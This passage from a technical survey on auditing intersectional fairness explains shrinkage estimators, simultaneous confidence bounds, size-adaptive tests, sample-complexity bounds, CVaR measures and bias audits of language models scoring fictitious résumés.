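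However, smoothing pulls a yes-or-no rate towards 50%, which may be far from the overall rate. If a foundation funds 5% of applicants overall and none of the 10 in a particular cell, the smoothed rate for that cell is $1/12$, or 8.3%, so a group that received nothing appears to do better than average. Centring the imaginary observations on the overall rate would avoid this.

Foulds and colleagues suggest another variant for models that put nearly everyone in the same class. It replaces each decision with the probability the model assigned to it, which gives less erratic results. For an ordinary classifier on Adult, the differential fairness measure $\epsilon$ was 2.115 from the decisions and 1.646 from the probabilities. These figures measure different things, so the lower one is not necessarily more accurate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the two measures can disagree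 almost completely. If a lender approves scores above 0.5, and everyone in one subgroup scores 0.51 while everyone in another scores 0.49, the approval rates are 100% and 0%, but the average probabilities differ by only 2 percentage points.

Smoothing cannot supply missing information. Foulds and colleagues prove that the accuracy of a subgroup's estimated rate depends on the number of people in that subgroup, so more data improves the estimate only if it includes more people from that subgroup.

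### Shrinkage towards larger groups

Shrinkage moves a small cell's estimate towards a value predicted from larger groups. In its simplest form, the prediction is the overall average, and the cell's own rate gets a weight of

$$\frac{n}{n+\lambda},$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the cell and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use this weight for a related purpose, comparing how stable a model's explanations are across small intersectional groups.

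Empirical Bayes, which Herlihy and colleagues test, chooses the strength from the data. In effect it sets $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single decision and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates across cells. The auditor estimates $\tau^2$ much as Lum and colleagues do, by subtracting the spread that sampling would produce from the observed spread. If the true rates are identical across cells, the estimate is at or near zero and almost all the spurious gaps vanish.

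For the cell with 2 approvals among 10 applicants, take $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and suppose that true rates vary between cells with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that $\tau^2 = 0.01$. Then $\lambda = 25$ and the cell's own rate gets a weight of $10/35$, about 0.29. The estimate is

$$0.50 + 0.286 \times (0.20 - 0.50) \approx 0.414.$$

The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 8.6.

The overall average may be a poor prediction, however. If the lender approves fewer women and fewer Black people in general, a low rate for Black women is hardly surprising. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use a regression that predicts each cell's rate from its attributes. For the diabetes data, the model has a term for each of the 4 racial groups, 4 age bands and 2 sexes, and one for each of the 32 cells. It also has 7 terms for other information, such as how many times a group's patients had been in hospital in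 the previous year. If $Z_a$ is the observed rate in cell $a$, $\hat\mu_a$ the regression's estimate, $\sigma_a$ the standard error and $\theta_j$ the coefficients, the regression minimises

$$\sum_a \frac{(\hat\mu_a - Z_a)^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \kappa \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$

The first sum rewards a close fit, especially to large cells, whose rates are more certain. The second penalises every term the model uses and sets many coefficients to exactly zero, a technique called the lasso. The model reproduces the raw rates when $\kappa = 0$ and gives every cell the same rate when $\kappa$ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose $\kappa$ by cross-validation. They fit the model to nine-tenths of the data, check its predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth.

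Suppose the terms for sex, race and age predict a rate of 35% for the cell of ten applicants, but its observed rate is 20%. If the other coefficients stay fixed, the penalty reduces this 15-point gap by $\kappa\sigma_a^2/2$, which is 10 points when $\kappa = 8$ and $\sigma_a^2 = 0.025$. The estimate is therefore 30%, 5 points below the predicted rate. In a cell of 100 people, the penalty would reduce the gap by only 1 point.

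Herlihy and colleagues tested these methods by repeatedly drawing 5,000 records from 73,988 hospital admissions and comparing the estimates with the rates in the full data. Across six performance measures, shrinkage estimates were much more accurate than the raw rates, particularly in groups of 25 or fewer. The regression tended to do best on small groups, but empirical Bayes came close and did slightly better on large ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from shrinking the estimates, whichever method is used. A practical advantage of the regression is that it comes with confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

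### When one cell really is unusual

Shrinkage relies on cells resembling one another, so it can hide a disparity that affects only one of them. The checkerboard classifier is an extreme case. Its true rates are 0% and 100%, but a regression on sex and race pulls every cell's estimate towards 50%.

Under the assumptions above, empirical Bayes cuts the root-mean-square error, a standard measure of typical error, from about 16 points to 8 on average for cells of ten applicants. But if the true rate in the example cell is 20%, the error there rises from 13 points to 22, and this is the cell an audit most needs to find. The regression's separate term for each cell offers some protection, but the penalty used here would completely remove a 9-point shortfall peculiar to this cell.

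The evidence from the diabetes data concerns the average error across groups, but an audit of the largest gap depends on the extremes, and shrunk estimates are less spread out than the true rates. Suppose the true rates of 1,024 groups of 50 people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest true gap would be about 34 points, the largest raw gap about 42, and the largest shrunk gap about 28. The correction would therefore replace an overestimate of 8 points with an underestimate of 6.

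Shrinkage is still useful for estimating each cell's rate, but there is reason not to report the maximum of the shrunk rates as the largest gap. An auditor can print the raw rate beside the shrunk one. If the two differ greatly, the estimate depends mainly on what the model assumes about similar groups.

### Confidence bounds for every subgroup at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, leave the observed gaps as they are and calculate margins of error that hold for all subgroups simultaneously. They use the bootstrap as follows:

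1. Calculate every subgroup's gap in the real data.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and calculate the gaps again.
3. Adjust each change for the size of the subgroup and record the largest.
4. Repeat many times and find the value that 95% of the recorded changes do not exceed.
5. Convert that value into a margin for each subgroup and subtract it from the observed gap.

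This gives a lower bound on each true gap. In large samples, there is a 5% chance that at least one bound is wrong. The method corrects for multiple testing because it records the largest change in each draw. It also accounts for overlap between subgroups, such as women and Black women, whose errors tend to be correlated. The Bonferroni correction ignores that overlap, so it can be stricter than necessary.

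A version with upper bounds lets an auditor certify that no gap exceeds a given size. Cherian and Candès also used lower bounds to certify how often a model's predicted ranges contain the true value, where the target was 90%. They used artificial data with one input between 0 and 5, and checked 1,275 overlapping intervals of that input. With 95% confidence, the predicted ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time on every interval of length 2.

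The adjustment for size in step 3 is the hard part. Without it, the noisiest small subgroups would set the margin for every subgroup. The first adjustment that Cherian and Candès consider makes the bounds useless for all but the largest groups. A better one makes the margin shrink as the square root of subgroup size grows, as in an ordinary confidence interval, but only for subgroups above a minimum share of the data that the auditor chooses, such as 1%. Below that share, the margin widens much faster. With the settings they recommend, a subgroup with 0.1% of the data gets a margin 100 times as wide as a subgroup with 1%, compared with about 3 times for an ordinary interval. The audit still includes the smallest subgroups, but their margins are too wide to be informative.

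Cherian and Candès offer a looser guarantee for finding disparities than for certifying their absence. They applied it to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people, testing whether the false positive rate in each of 58 groups was more than 5 points above average. They limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, to 10% rather than trying to prevent every false alarm. They reason that wrongly flagging a group usually does less harm than wrongly certifying that a model is fair.

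### Tests that adapt to subgroup size

Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing (SAFT), a method from Ferrara and colleagues, compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, using the number of approvals and refusals in each of the two groups. If all four counts are at least 30, SAFT uses the ordinary 95% interval, which is the observed gap in approval rates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If any count is lower, it adds one to each count, simulates many pairs of approval rates that are plausible given the results, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. In both cases, SAFT reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

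The ordinary formula fails badly in tiny groups. One Adult test set contained two girls under 18 in the "Other" racial category, and the model predicted a high income for neither. A rate of 0% makes the group's estimated standard error zero, so the ordinary interval for the gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two identical results only reproduces them. SAFT's small-sample interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points. For the 1,522 Black people in the data, the ordinary and small-sample intervals agreed to within about 0.3 points.

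Some groups are too small for the test to find a disadvantage even if every member is refused. When the lender refuses half of all applicants, the test finds a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if at least 9 are refused. When the lender refuses 90% of applicants, even a group whose members are all refused must have at least 35 members, because in a smaller group that result is too likely to happen by chance. This is a serious limitation for jobs and grants, where most applicants from every group fail.

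Ferrara and colleagues compared SAFT with a fixed threshold of 10 points on 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult. For one small COMPAS group, the threshold found a violation in about half the splits, while SAFT consistently found none. For one large Adult group, SAFT detected a gap that the threshold missed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that the method helps reduce false positives and false negatives. That is plausible compared with a fixed threshold that treats all groups alike, but SAFT still misses many real disparities in small groups.

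Significance testing also has a drawback in large subgroups. With two groups of 500,000 applicants, a difference of about 0.2 points can be statistically significant, although few people would consider it important. Because SAFT's basic procedure tests one subgroup at a time, an auditor who applies it to 1,024 cells still has to correct for multiple testing.

### Counting only the significant part of a gap

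*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns SAFT's yes-or-no answer into a score. The significant excess of a subgroup is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval. If the interval for a gap runs from $\ell$ to $u$, then

$$\text{significant excess} = \max(0,\ \ell,\ -u).$$

If the interval contains zero, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the gap minus the amount that chance could plausibly explain. The score has the same units as the gap, so it distinguishes a trivial disparity in a large group from a severe one.

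The next table applies this to the cell where the lender approves 2 of 10 applicants, and to larger cells with the same 20% approval rate. The approval rate for everyone else is 50%. The shrunk gaps use empirical Bayes with $\lambda = 25$. Gaps, intervals and scores are in percentage points.

| Applicants | Approved | Observed gap | Shrunk gap | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
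| 10 | 2 | −30 | −8.6 | −44 to +2 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | −30 | −24.0 | −37 to −21 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 200 | −30 | −29.3 | −33 to −27 | 27 |

For the cell of 10, SAFT adds one approval and one refusal, which gives a plausible range of 6% to 52% for the true rate. Since 52% is above everyone else's rate, the score is zero. If the lender had approved one applicant instead of two, the range would have ended at 41% and the score would have been about 9 points.

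The paper averages the scores over all subgroups rather than taking the maximum. In the example with 1,024 identical cells, the average observed gap is 5.6 points and the average significant excess is only about 0.1, so the score removes nearly all the noise. The largest excess would still typically be about 10 points, because the intervals are not corrected for multiple testing. Using the largest excess as a maximum subgroup disparity would require wider intervals.

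The number of confirmed disparities varies widely between real datasets. An ordinary classifier on Adult had about 61 gaps in true positive rates that were statistically significant after correcting for multiple testing, out of 221 subgroups in which the researchers could measure a gap. The test data contained about 35 more subgroups for which they could not calculate one. On a German credit dataset, with 31 subgroups and 500 people in the test data, the average was 0.3 significant gaps.

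### When zero means too few people to tell

A significant excess of zero can mean either that any disparity is small or that the cell has too few people to tell. Suppose a cell of 10,000 people has a gap of half a point, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.5. It scores zero, and the auditor can rule out a large disparity. The cell of 10 also scores zero, but its interval allows for a shortfall of 44 points. Herlihy and colleagues had the same problem with the diabetes data, where their tests found no significant variation in false negative rates between groups. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model performed equally well for everyone.

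*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measured how often a real gap is detected, using simulated data in which some cells had a true positive rate of 70%, compared with 85% in the main group. The significance test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when a cell had 5 people with positive labels, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. It also flagged about 7% of cells that had no gap, so at the smallest size it was hardly more likely to flag a real 15-point gap than to flag a cell without one.

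Adding attributes makes this worse. If new attributes split the cell of 100 applicants into ten cells with two approvals each, the significant excess falls from 21 points to zero in every cell, even though the lender's decisions are unchanged. As with size-weighted gaps, keeping the broader subgroups in the audit keeps the original disparity visible, but it does not help a small group whose treatment differs from that of every larger group that contains it. SAFER, the paper's training method, has the same weakness because it largely ignores gaps below a significance threshold.

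The paper acknowledges this and recommends treating such subgroups as "unresolved". It advises auditors to publish the observed gaps, their intervals, the number of people in each subgroup and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. This is much better than printing a zero and takes almost no extra work. An auditor can then separate subgroups with a confirmed disparity from those where the interval rules out any gap large enough to matter, and list the rest as unresolved. Even when the observed gap is zero, ruling out a gap of more than 10 points takes nearly 100 people in a subgroup, so the unresolved list may well be the longest in a detailed intersectional audit.

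More data would help, but some groups will always be small. Moore had this problem in her suit against Hughes Helicopters, when the courts restricted her to statistics about Black women. For such groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the decisions were made, including which features the model uses, how they relate to the protected attributes, and what evidence of the organisation's practices is in its records. For a subgroup of ten applicants, an auditor could read all ten files.

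## How much data a test of the largest gap needs

An audit's sample complexity is the number of people it needs for a given accuracy. How fast this number grows as protected attributes are added depends on whether each subgroup's gap is multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. For gaps weighted this way, Kearns and colleagues and Němeček and colleagues find that it grows in proportion to the number of attributes. For gaps that count in full, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to the number of cells, which doubles with every two-valued attribute.

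### Size-weighted gaps

The size-weighted gap of a subgroup $g$, before taking the absolute value, is the population average of $x(D-\bar r)$, where $x$ is 1 for members of $g$ and 0 for everyone else, $D$ is the decision, and $\bar r$ is the overall selection rate. This is an average over everyone, so a sample of $N$ people provides $N$ observations, however few of them belong to $g$.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. For $N$ independent observations that all lie within a range of length 1, the chance of an error larger than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. With $d$ two-valued attributes there are $3^d$ groups to consider, including the whole population. The union bound then limits the chance that any of several things goes wrong to the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at or below $\delta$, the auditor needs

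$$2\cdot 3^d e^{-2Nt^2} \le \delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{d\ln 3+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The auditor has to estimate $\bar r$ from the same sample, which adds an error of at most $t$. Every weighted gap is therefore within $2t$ of its true value, and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes

$$N = \frac{2\left(d\ln 3+\ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

people. The number of subgroups is exponential in $d$, but only its logarithm enters the formula. For 95% confidence and an accuracy of 0.05, ten attributes take about 11,700 people and twenty take about 20,500, although the number of subgroups rises from 59,048 to 3.5 billion.

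Němeček and colleagues use the same argument for Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, the largest difference between a subgroup's shares of two populations. They show that the true value exceeds the estimate by more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with a probability of at most $2\delta$. Here $N$ is the size of the smaller of the two samples, which matters when approvals are rare. If a foundation funds 2% of applicants, it takes 50 applicants on average to add one person to the smaller sample.

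They also tested the measure on US census data with 3 to 14 protected attributes, which gave up to more than five billion possible subgroups. They drew samples of increasing size, from 1,000 people up to the full datasets of roughly 10,000 to 380,000. The estimates settled near their full-data values at much smaller sample sizes than those for total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all cells.

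Kearns and colleagues prove their result, Theorem 2.11, using the VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways a family of groups can divide up a set of people. The VC dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, which is about $1.6d$ here. This approach can also handle infinite families, such as groups defined by every possible age cut-off. The theorem covers every classifier in a chosen family at once, which makes it useful for training as well as auditing. Kearns and colleagues conclude that the amount of data needed is not a large obstacle and devote the rest of the paper to computation.

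However, an auditor learns very little about small cells from the guarantee. Ten evenly split attributes produce 1,024 cells, each with about 0.1% of the population, so a cell's weighted gap cannot exceed 0.001. An auditor who collected no data and estimated every weighted gap as zero would still be within 0.001 of the truth. To get a cell's unweighted gap, the auditor has to divide the weighted gap by the cell's share of the population, which multiplies any error by 1,024. Estimating the unweighted gap to within 0.1 therefore requires a weighted gap accurate to within about 0.0001.

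### Unweighted gaps

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove their lower bound by comparing two hypothetical populations, each with $|G|$ cells of equal size. Every cell in the first has a selection rate of 50%. The second is the same except that one cell has a rate of about $50\%+\varepsilon$. An audit that can detect a largest gap of $\varepsilon$ must be able to tell these populations apart.

Only people in the unusual cell help distinguish the two populations, because everyone else has the same chance of selection in both. A sample of $n$ people contains about $n/|G|$ members of that cell. Telling a rate of 50% from one of $50\%+\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations from the cell, because the standard error, $0.5/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ people, has to be smaller than $\varepsilon$. The whole sample therefore needs on the order of $|G|/\varepsilon^2$ people.

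The formal proof measures how much the two populations overlap. For one randomly chosen person, a standard measure of overlap (the sum, over all possible observations, of the square root of the product of their two probabilities) is at least $1-2\varepsilon^2/|G|$. Overlaps multiply across independent people, which leads to

$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac12\left(1-\sqrt{2\left(1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{|G|}\right)^n\right)}\right)$$

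for any test, where the error rate is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Tossing a coin has an error rate of 50%. With 50,000 people, a threshold of 0.1 and 18 two-valued attributes, the bound is about 46%, so no test can do much better than the coin. This is hardly surprising, because 50,000 people cannot even put one person in each of the 262,144 cells.

The practical limit is far below 18. The bound compares just two populations, so it holds even for an auditor who already knows which cell to examine. A real auditor has to search for it. If the unusual cell is equally likely to be any of the $|G|$ cells, a similar calculation gives, to a close approximation,

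$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac12-\frac14\sqrt{\frac{e^{4n\varepsilon^2/|G|}-1}{|G|}}.$$

With the same 50,000 people, this is already about 48% at ten attributes. Each of the 1,024 cells then has about 49 people, and a 10-point gap in one of them can't reliably be told apart from the chance errors in the others. Having to search the cells for the largest gap raises the number of people needed to the order of $|G|\ln|G|/\varepsilon^2$.

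Ordinary margins of error lead to a similar limit. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points around a rate of 50% requires 96 people per cell, so 50,000 people are enough for nine attributes, which make 512 cells of about 98 people. If all the intervals have to hold at once, the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to seven attributes. Each cell then has 391 people and needs about 315, whereas with eight attributes it would have 195 and need about 347.

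The next table shows how quickly the two requirements diverge. Both columns are for 95% confidence in all the estimates at once. The weighted column covers every subgroup, and the unweighted column uses equal-sized cells with rates near 50%.

| Two-valued attributes | Cells | People needed for weighted gaps within 0.02 | People needed for unweighted cell rates within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 46,000 | 8,000 |
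| 10 | 1,024 | 73,000 | 422,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 101,000 | 19 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 128,000 | 780 million |

Equal cells are a favourable case for a random sample, because in practice the smallest cell determines how many people the auditor needs. The limits are also lower for error rates. If 10% of 50,000 applicants would default, an audit of false positive rates can use only those 5,000 people, and the limits of nine and seven attributes fall to five and four.

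Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite Theorem 2.11 of Kearns and colleagues as showing that on the order of $|G|/\varepsilon^2$ people are enough to estimate the unweighted gap. But the theorem bounds the error in a cell's gap multiplied by its share of the population, and this bound depends on the number of cells only through the VC dimension. Dividing by a share of $1/|G|$ to recover the unweighted gap would give a requirement that grows with $|G|^2$. Their figure is still close to correct, since a separate margin of error for each cell takes on the order of $|G|\ln|G|/\varepsilon^2$ people. The mistaken citation does not affect their own lower bound.

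### Averaging over the worst-treated groups

As an alternative to the largest gap, Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose a measure based on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which in finance is the average loss in the worst outcomes. Here it is the average gap over the worst-treated share of groups. If $\Delta_g$ is the absolute gap of group $g$ and the weights $w_g$ add up to 1, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\;\max_{Q:\,\sum_{g\in Q} w_g\le 1-\alpha}\;\sum_{g\in Q} w_g\Delta_g.$$

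With $\alpha = 0.9$, this averages over the worst tenth. With $\alpha = 0$ it is the ordinary average gap, and with equal weights and $1-\alpha = 1/|G|$ it is the largest gap. For model A, the lender that approves 60% of white men and 30% of Black women, weighting by population share gives an average gap of 6.4 points over all applicants, 10.8 over the worst half and 22 over the worst tenth. "Worst" means furthest from the average in either direction, so the worst half consists of Black women and white men.

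The proposed test does not estimate CVaR directly. It estimates the variance of the selection rates across groups, which is easier, and relies on the inequality

$$\sum_g w_g r_g^2-\Big(\sum_g w_g r_g\Big)^2 = \sum_g w_g\Delta_g^2 \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha^2.$$

Leaving out the groups outside $Q$ can only lower the sum of squares, and within $Q$ the average of the squares is at least the square of the average. So if CVaR is at least $\varepsilon$, the variance is at least $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon^2$. The test reports a disparity when the estimated variance reaches half that value.

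The test needs less data because of how it estimates $r_g^2$. If two people come from the same group, the chance that the classifier selects both is $r_g^2$, so the share of pairs in which it selects both is an unbiased estimate. One pair gives almost no information about its group, but the errors average out over many groups, so the auditor never needs a good estimate for any single group.

A random sample of $n$ people contains about $n^2/(2|G|)$ pairs from the same group if the groups are equal in size. Pairs start to appear once $n$ is around $\sqrt{|G|}$, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. For groups of equal size and weight, the number of people needed is on the order of

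$$\frac{\sqrt{|G|}}{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\varepsilon^4}.$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, with equal weights, no test based on a random sample can avoid the factor of $\sqrt{|G|}$. This factor is much smaller than $|G|$, but it still grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Each extra two-valued attribute multiplies the first term by about 1.4 instead of 2.

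If the groups have unequal weights and the auditor can sample each in proportion to $w_g^{2/3}$, the first term uses an effective number of groups, $2^{H}$, instead of $|G|$. Here $H = 3\log_2\sum_g w_g^{2/3}$ is the Rényi entropy of order 2/3, which is higher when the weights are spread more evenly. For ten independent attributes that each single out 5% of people, the 1,024 groups count as only about 18. This number is low because rare combinations have almost no weight, so the smallest groups again have little effect on the measure.

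For a threshold of 0.1 and the worst tenth of groups, a rough calculation suggests that the test needs about a million pairs to keep its error rate near 2%. With ten attributes, a random sample of 50,000 people contains 1.2 million pairs, so the test can handle somewhat more attributes than the seven that simultaneous intervals allow. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the same sample could support 25 attributes, but their impossibility proof merely stops applying at that point, which does not show that a test would work. With 25 attributes, the sample would contain about 37 pairs, far fewer than the million this test needs.

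### Simulations, and what CVaR can miss

In the same paper's simulations, a random fifth of the groups had a selection rate of 5% and the rest had a rate of 50%. With 512 groups, the CVaR test generally made more errors as $\alpha$ approached 1 and the average covered fewer groups. With only 256 people, the choice of $\alpha$ made little difference because the sample was too small at any value.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared CVaR tests on 1,024 groups with a simple test that flags the model if the largest observed gap exceeds a threshold. They scored each test by the area under its curve of false negatives against false positives, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The simple test never got below 0.3, even with 1,500 people. The CVaR tests did much better when group sizes were very uneven, but when groups were the same size and the sample had 512 people, the CVaR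 test on a random sample did about as well as the simple test.

This set-up favours CVaR because an average over the worst groups is good at finding a severe disparity in a fifth of the groups, whereas the largest gap is hardest to estimate when only one group has a problem. The competing test was also weak. With 512 people in 1,024 equal groups, most groups have one member or none, and a group with one member always has an observed rate of 0% or 100%.

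CVaR can easily miss a single badly treated group. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of equal size and a lender approves half the applicants in every group except one, where it approves nobody. The largest gap is 50 points, but the average over the worst 100 groups is about half a point. That average would reach 10 points only if the lender refused everyone in about 20 groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overlook gaps in uniquely rare groups, though they expect this to be uncommon.

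The test can also give a false positive, because its guarantee covers only models whose CVaR is either exactly zero or at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose half the groups have a selection rate of 47% and half have 53%. No gap exceeds 3 points, but the variance is 0.0009. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.0005, so given enough data the test would report a disparity of at least 10 points. This is a serious drawback because few real models treat every group exactly alike. A positive result is better treated as a reason to look at the groups' rates than as a measurement of the disparity.

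### Choosing whom to sample

The results so far mostly concern random samples, which include few members of small groups. An auditor who can choose people by group can sample small groups directly. If a cell has 1% of the population and the audit needs 400 of its members, a random sample would have to include about 40,000 people, while sampling within the cell takes 400. The auditor can then weight each cell's rate by its population share to recover the overall rate.

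For the largest gap, this removes the penalty for unequal cells, but the data needed still grows with the number of cells. A thousand cells need a few hundred people each, because any one of them could have the largest gap.

For CVaR, choosing by group removes even that dependence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues pick groups at random, with probabilities in proportion to their weights, and take two people from each. Every person then belongs to a pair, and the number of people needed is on the order of

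$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\varepsilon^4},$$

whether there are a million groups or a billion. The result requires every group's weight to be very small, and the auditor must be able to find two people from any group selected.

With a threshold of 0.1 and the worst tenth of groups, the test still needs a million pairs, or two million people. Raising the threshold to 0.3 reduces this to about 25,000 people, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the threshold. In the simulation with 1,024 equal groups, sampling by group was almost perfect with 100 people. But a fifth of those groups had a severe disparity, so ten groups chosen at random would include at least one of them 89% of the time.

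### Language models and made-up applicants

An auditor of a language model can test it on invented people. The auditor writes a job application, attaches names that suggest different races and sexes, and asks the model to judge each version. No subgroup has to be small, because the auditor can add another applicant by sending another request.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and assigned each résumé a name at random. Compared with résumés with white men's names, those with Black women's names scored 0.38 points higher, those with white women's names 0.22 points higher and those with Black men's names 0.30 points lower.

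Averaged across men and women, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, because a deficit among men and an advantage among women nearly cancelled out. The largest difference between race-and-gender subgroups was 0.68 points, between Black women and Black men. If an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more (about 35% of candidates), Black women's chances of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. Gaps this small would be very hard to detect in most real hiring records.

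The version An and colleagues published in 2025 extended the study to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found differences in hiring chances of about 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower, according to the researchers' own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025).

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced applications with white-sounding names 2.1 points more often. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black-sounding names. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, whereas An and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. Among other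 differences between the studies, An and colleagues asked for a score, while Gao, Jiang and Yan asked for a yes or no, so how an auditor poses the question may affect even the direction of a gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests. They took 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and attached 40 names to each application, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants against one another. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the rankings, the order in which candidates were presented had an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic difference. This is good evidence against large gaps in these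 tasks. But the comparisons covered four demographic groups rather than the eight combinations of race and sex, so they could have missed a gap confined to one combination.

The number of requests also overstates how much information such an audit contains. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes 5,400 requests per model about start-up founders of two genders and six origins. That is 450 requests per cell, but each cell has only three names. If responses to the same name have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ names with $m$ requests each are worth about

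$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With three names, 150 requests each and a correlation of 0.05, this comes to 53. Even unlimited requests could not raise it above $k/\rho$, or 60. More names would help much more than more repetitions.

Using more names cannot remove every difference between invented applicants and real ones. Names are a weak signal of race and sex, as Vohra and Ravikiran note, and they also suggest social class. The models may also detect the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications also varied in quality, this fell to 2%, and there was still no significant gap.

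Random assignment itself creates a more basic limitation. Among real applicants, race and sex are related to schools, job histories and career breaks. An and colleagues removed these relationships so that any remaining difference must come from the name. Their résumés were also simpler and more uniform than real ones. Suppose a model ignores names and advances 50% of applicants without a career break and 30% of those with one. If 20% of women and 5% of men have had a break, the model advances 46% of women and 49% of men. An audit that gives career breaks to both sexes equally often would find no gap. Detecting this gap requires real applications, or invented ones that reproduce how career breaks differ between the cells. Estimating those differences again requires enough real people in each cell.

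## Finding the worst-treated subgroup without checking them all

An auditor with enough data still has to find the worst-treated subgroup among what may be billions of candidates. The search is harder when each gap is weighted by the subgroup's size. The largest unweighted gap from the overall rate always occurs in a cell, so a computer can find it by sorting the records once, although the cell may be too small for the result to mean much. The largest weighted gap can occur in a subgroup of any breadth, so checking the cells is not enough.

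### When listing every subgroup is practical

A computer can check the 59,048 subgroups of ten two-valued attributes almost instantly, and the 3.5 billion subgroups of twenty attributes are still manageable. Once the auditor has counted the people and approvals in each cell, each broader subgroup takes only one more addition per count (women are younger women plus older women). The full table for twenty attributes takes about 28 gigabytes of memory. Thirty attributes produce 206 trillion subgroups, too many to list realistically.

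The auditor can also skip empty subgroups. In Němeček and colleagues' 2025 paper, a comparison of Hawaii and Maine has 14 protected attributes and 5.77 billion possible subgroups. Each of the 13,837 people in the data belongs to only 16,383 subgroups, so together they occupy at most 227 million, which leaves at least 96% of the subgroups empty.

When gaps are weighted by size, the auditor can also skip small subgroups. Under model A, which approves 52% of applicants, a subgroup with population share $p$ cannot have a weighted gap above $0.52p$. White men have a weighted gap of 0.032, so no subgroup with less than 6.1% of applicants can have a larger one. Every subgroup inside such a subgroup is also below 6.1%, so the auditor can skip them all.

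### A badly treated subgroup as a prediction rule

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a large size-weighted gap is equivalent to a well-studied problem in learning theory. The two are linked because membership in a badly treated subgroup helps predict the model's decisions.

Take a rule that predicts approval for every member of subgroup $g$ and refusal for everyone else. It is right about the members whom the lender approved, who make up $p_g r_g$ of the population. It is also right about the non-members whom the lender refused, who make up $1-p_g-(\bar r-p_g r_g)$. Adding the two shares and rearranging gives

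$$\text{accuracy} = \underbrace{\bar r\,p_g+(1-\bar r)(1-p_g)}_{\text{accuracy if membership made no difference}} + 2\,p_g\,(r_g-\bar r).$$

The last term is twice the signed, size-weighted gap. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) proves an equivalent identity. If the lender approves half of all applicants, the first part is always 50%, so a weighted gap of $\gamma$ above the average gives an accuracy of $\tfrac12+2\gamma$. For a gap of the same size below the average, the opposite rule is equally accurate. In the checkerboard example, predicting refusal for Black women and approval for everyone else is right 75% of the time, which matches the weighted gap of 0.125.

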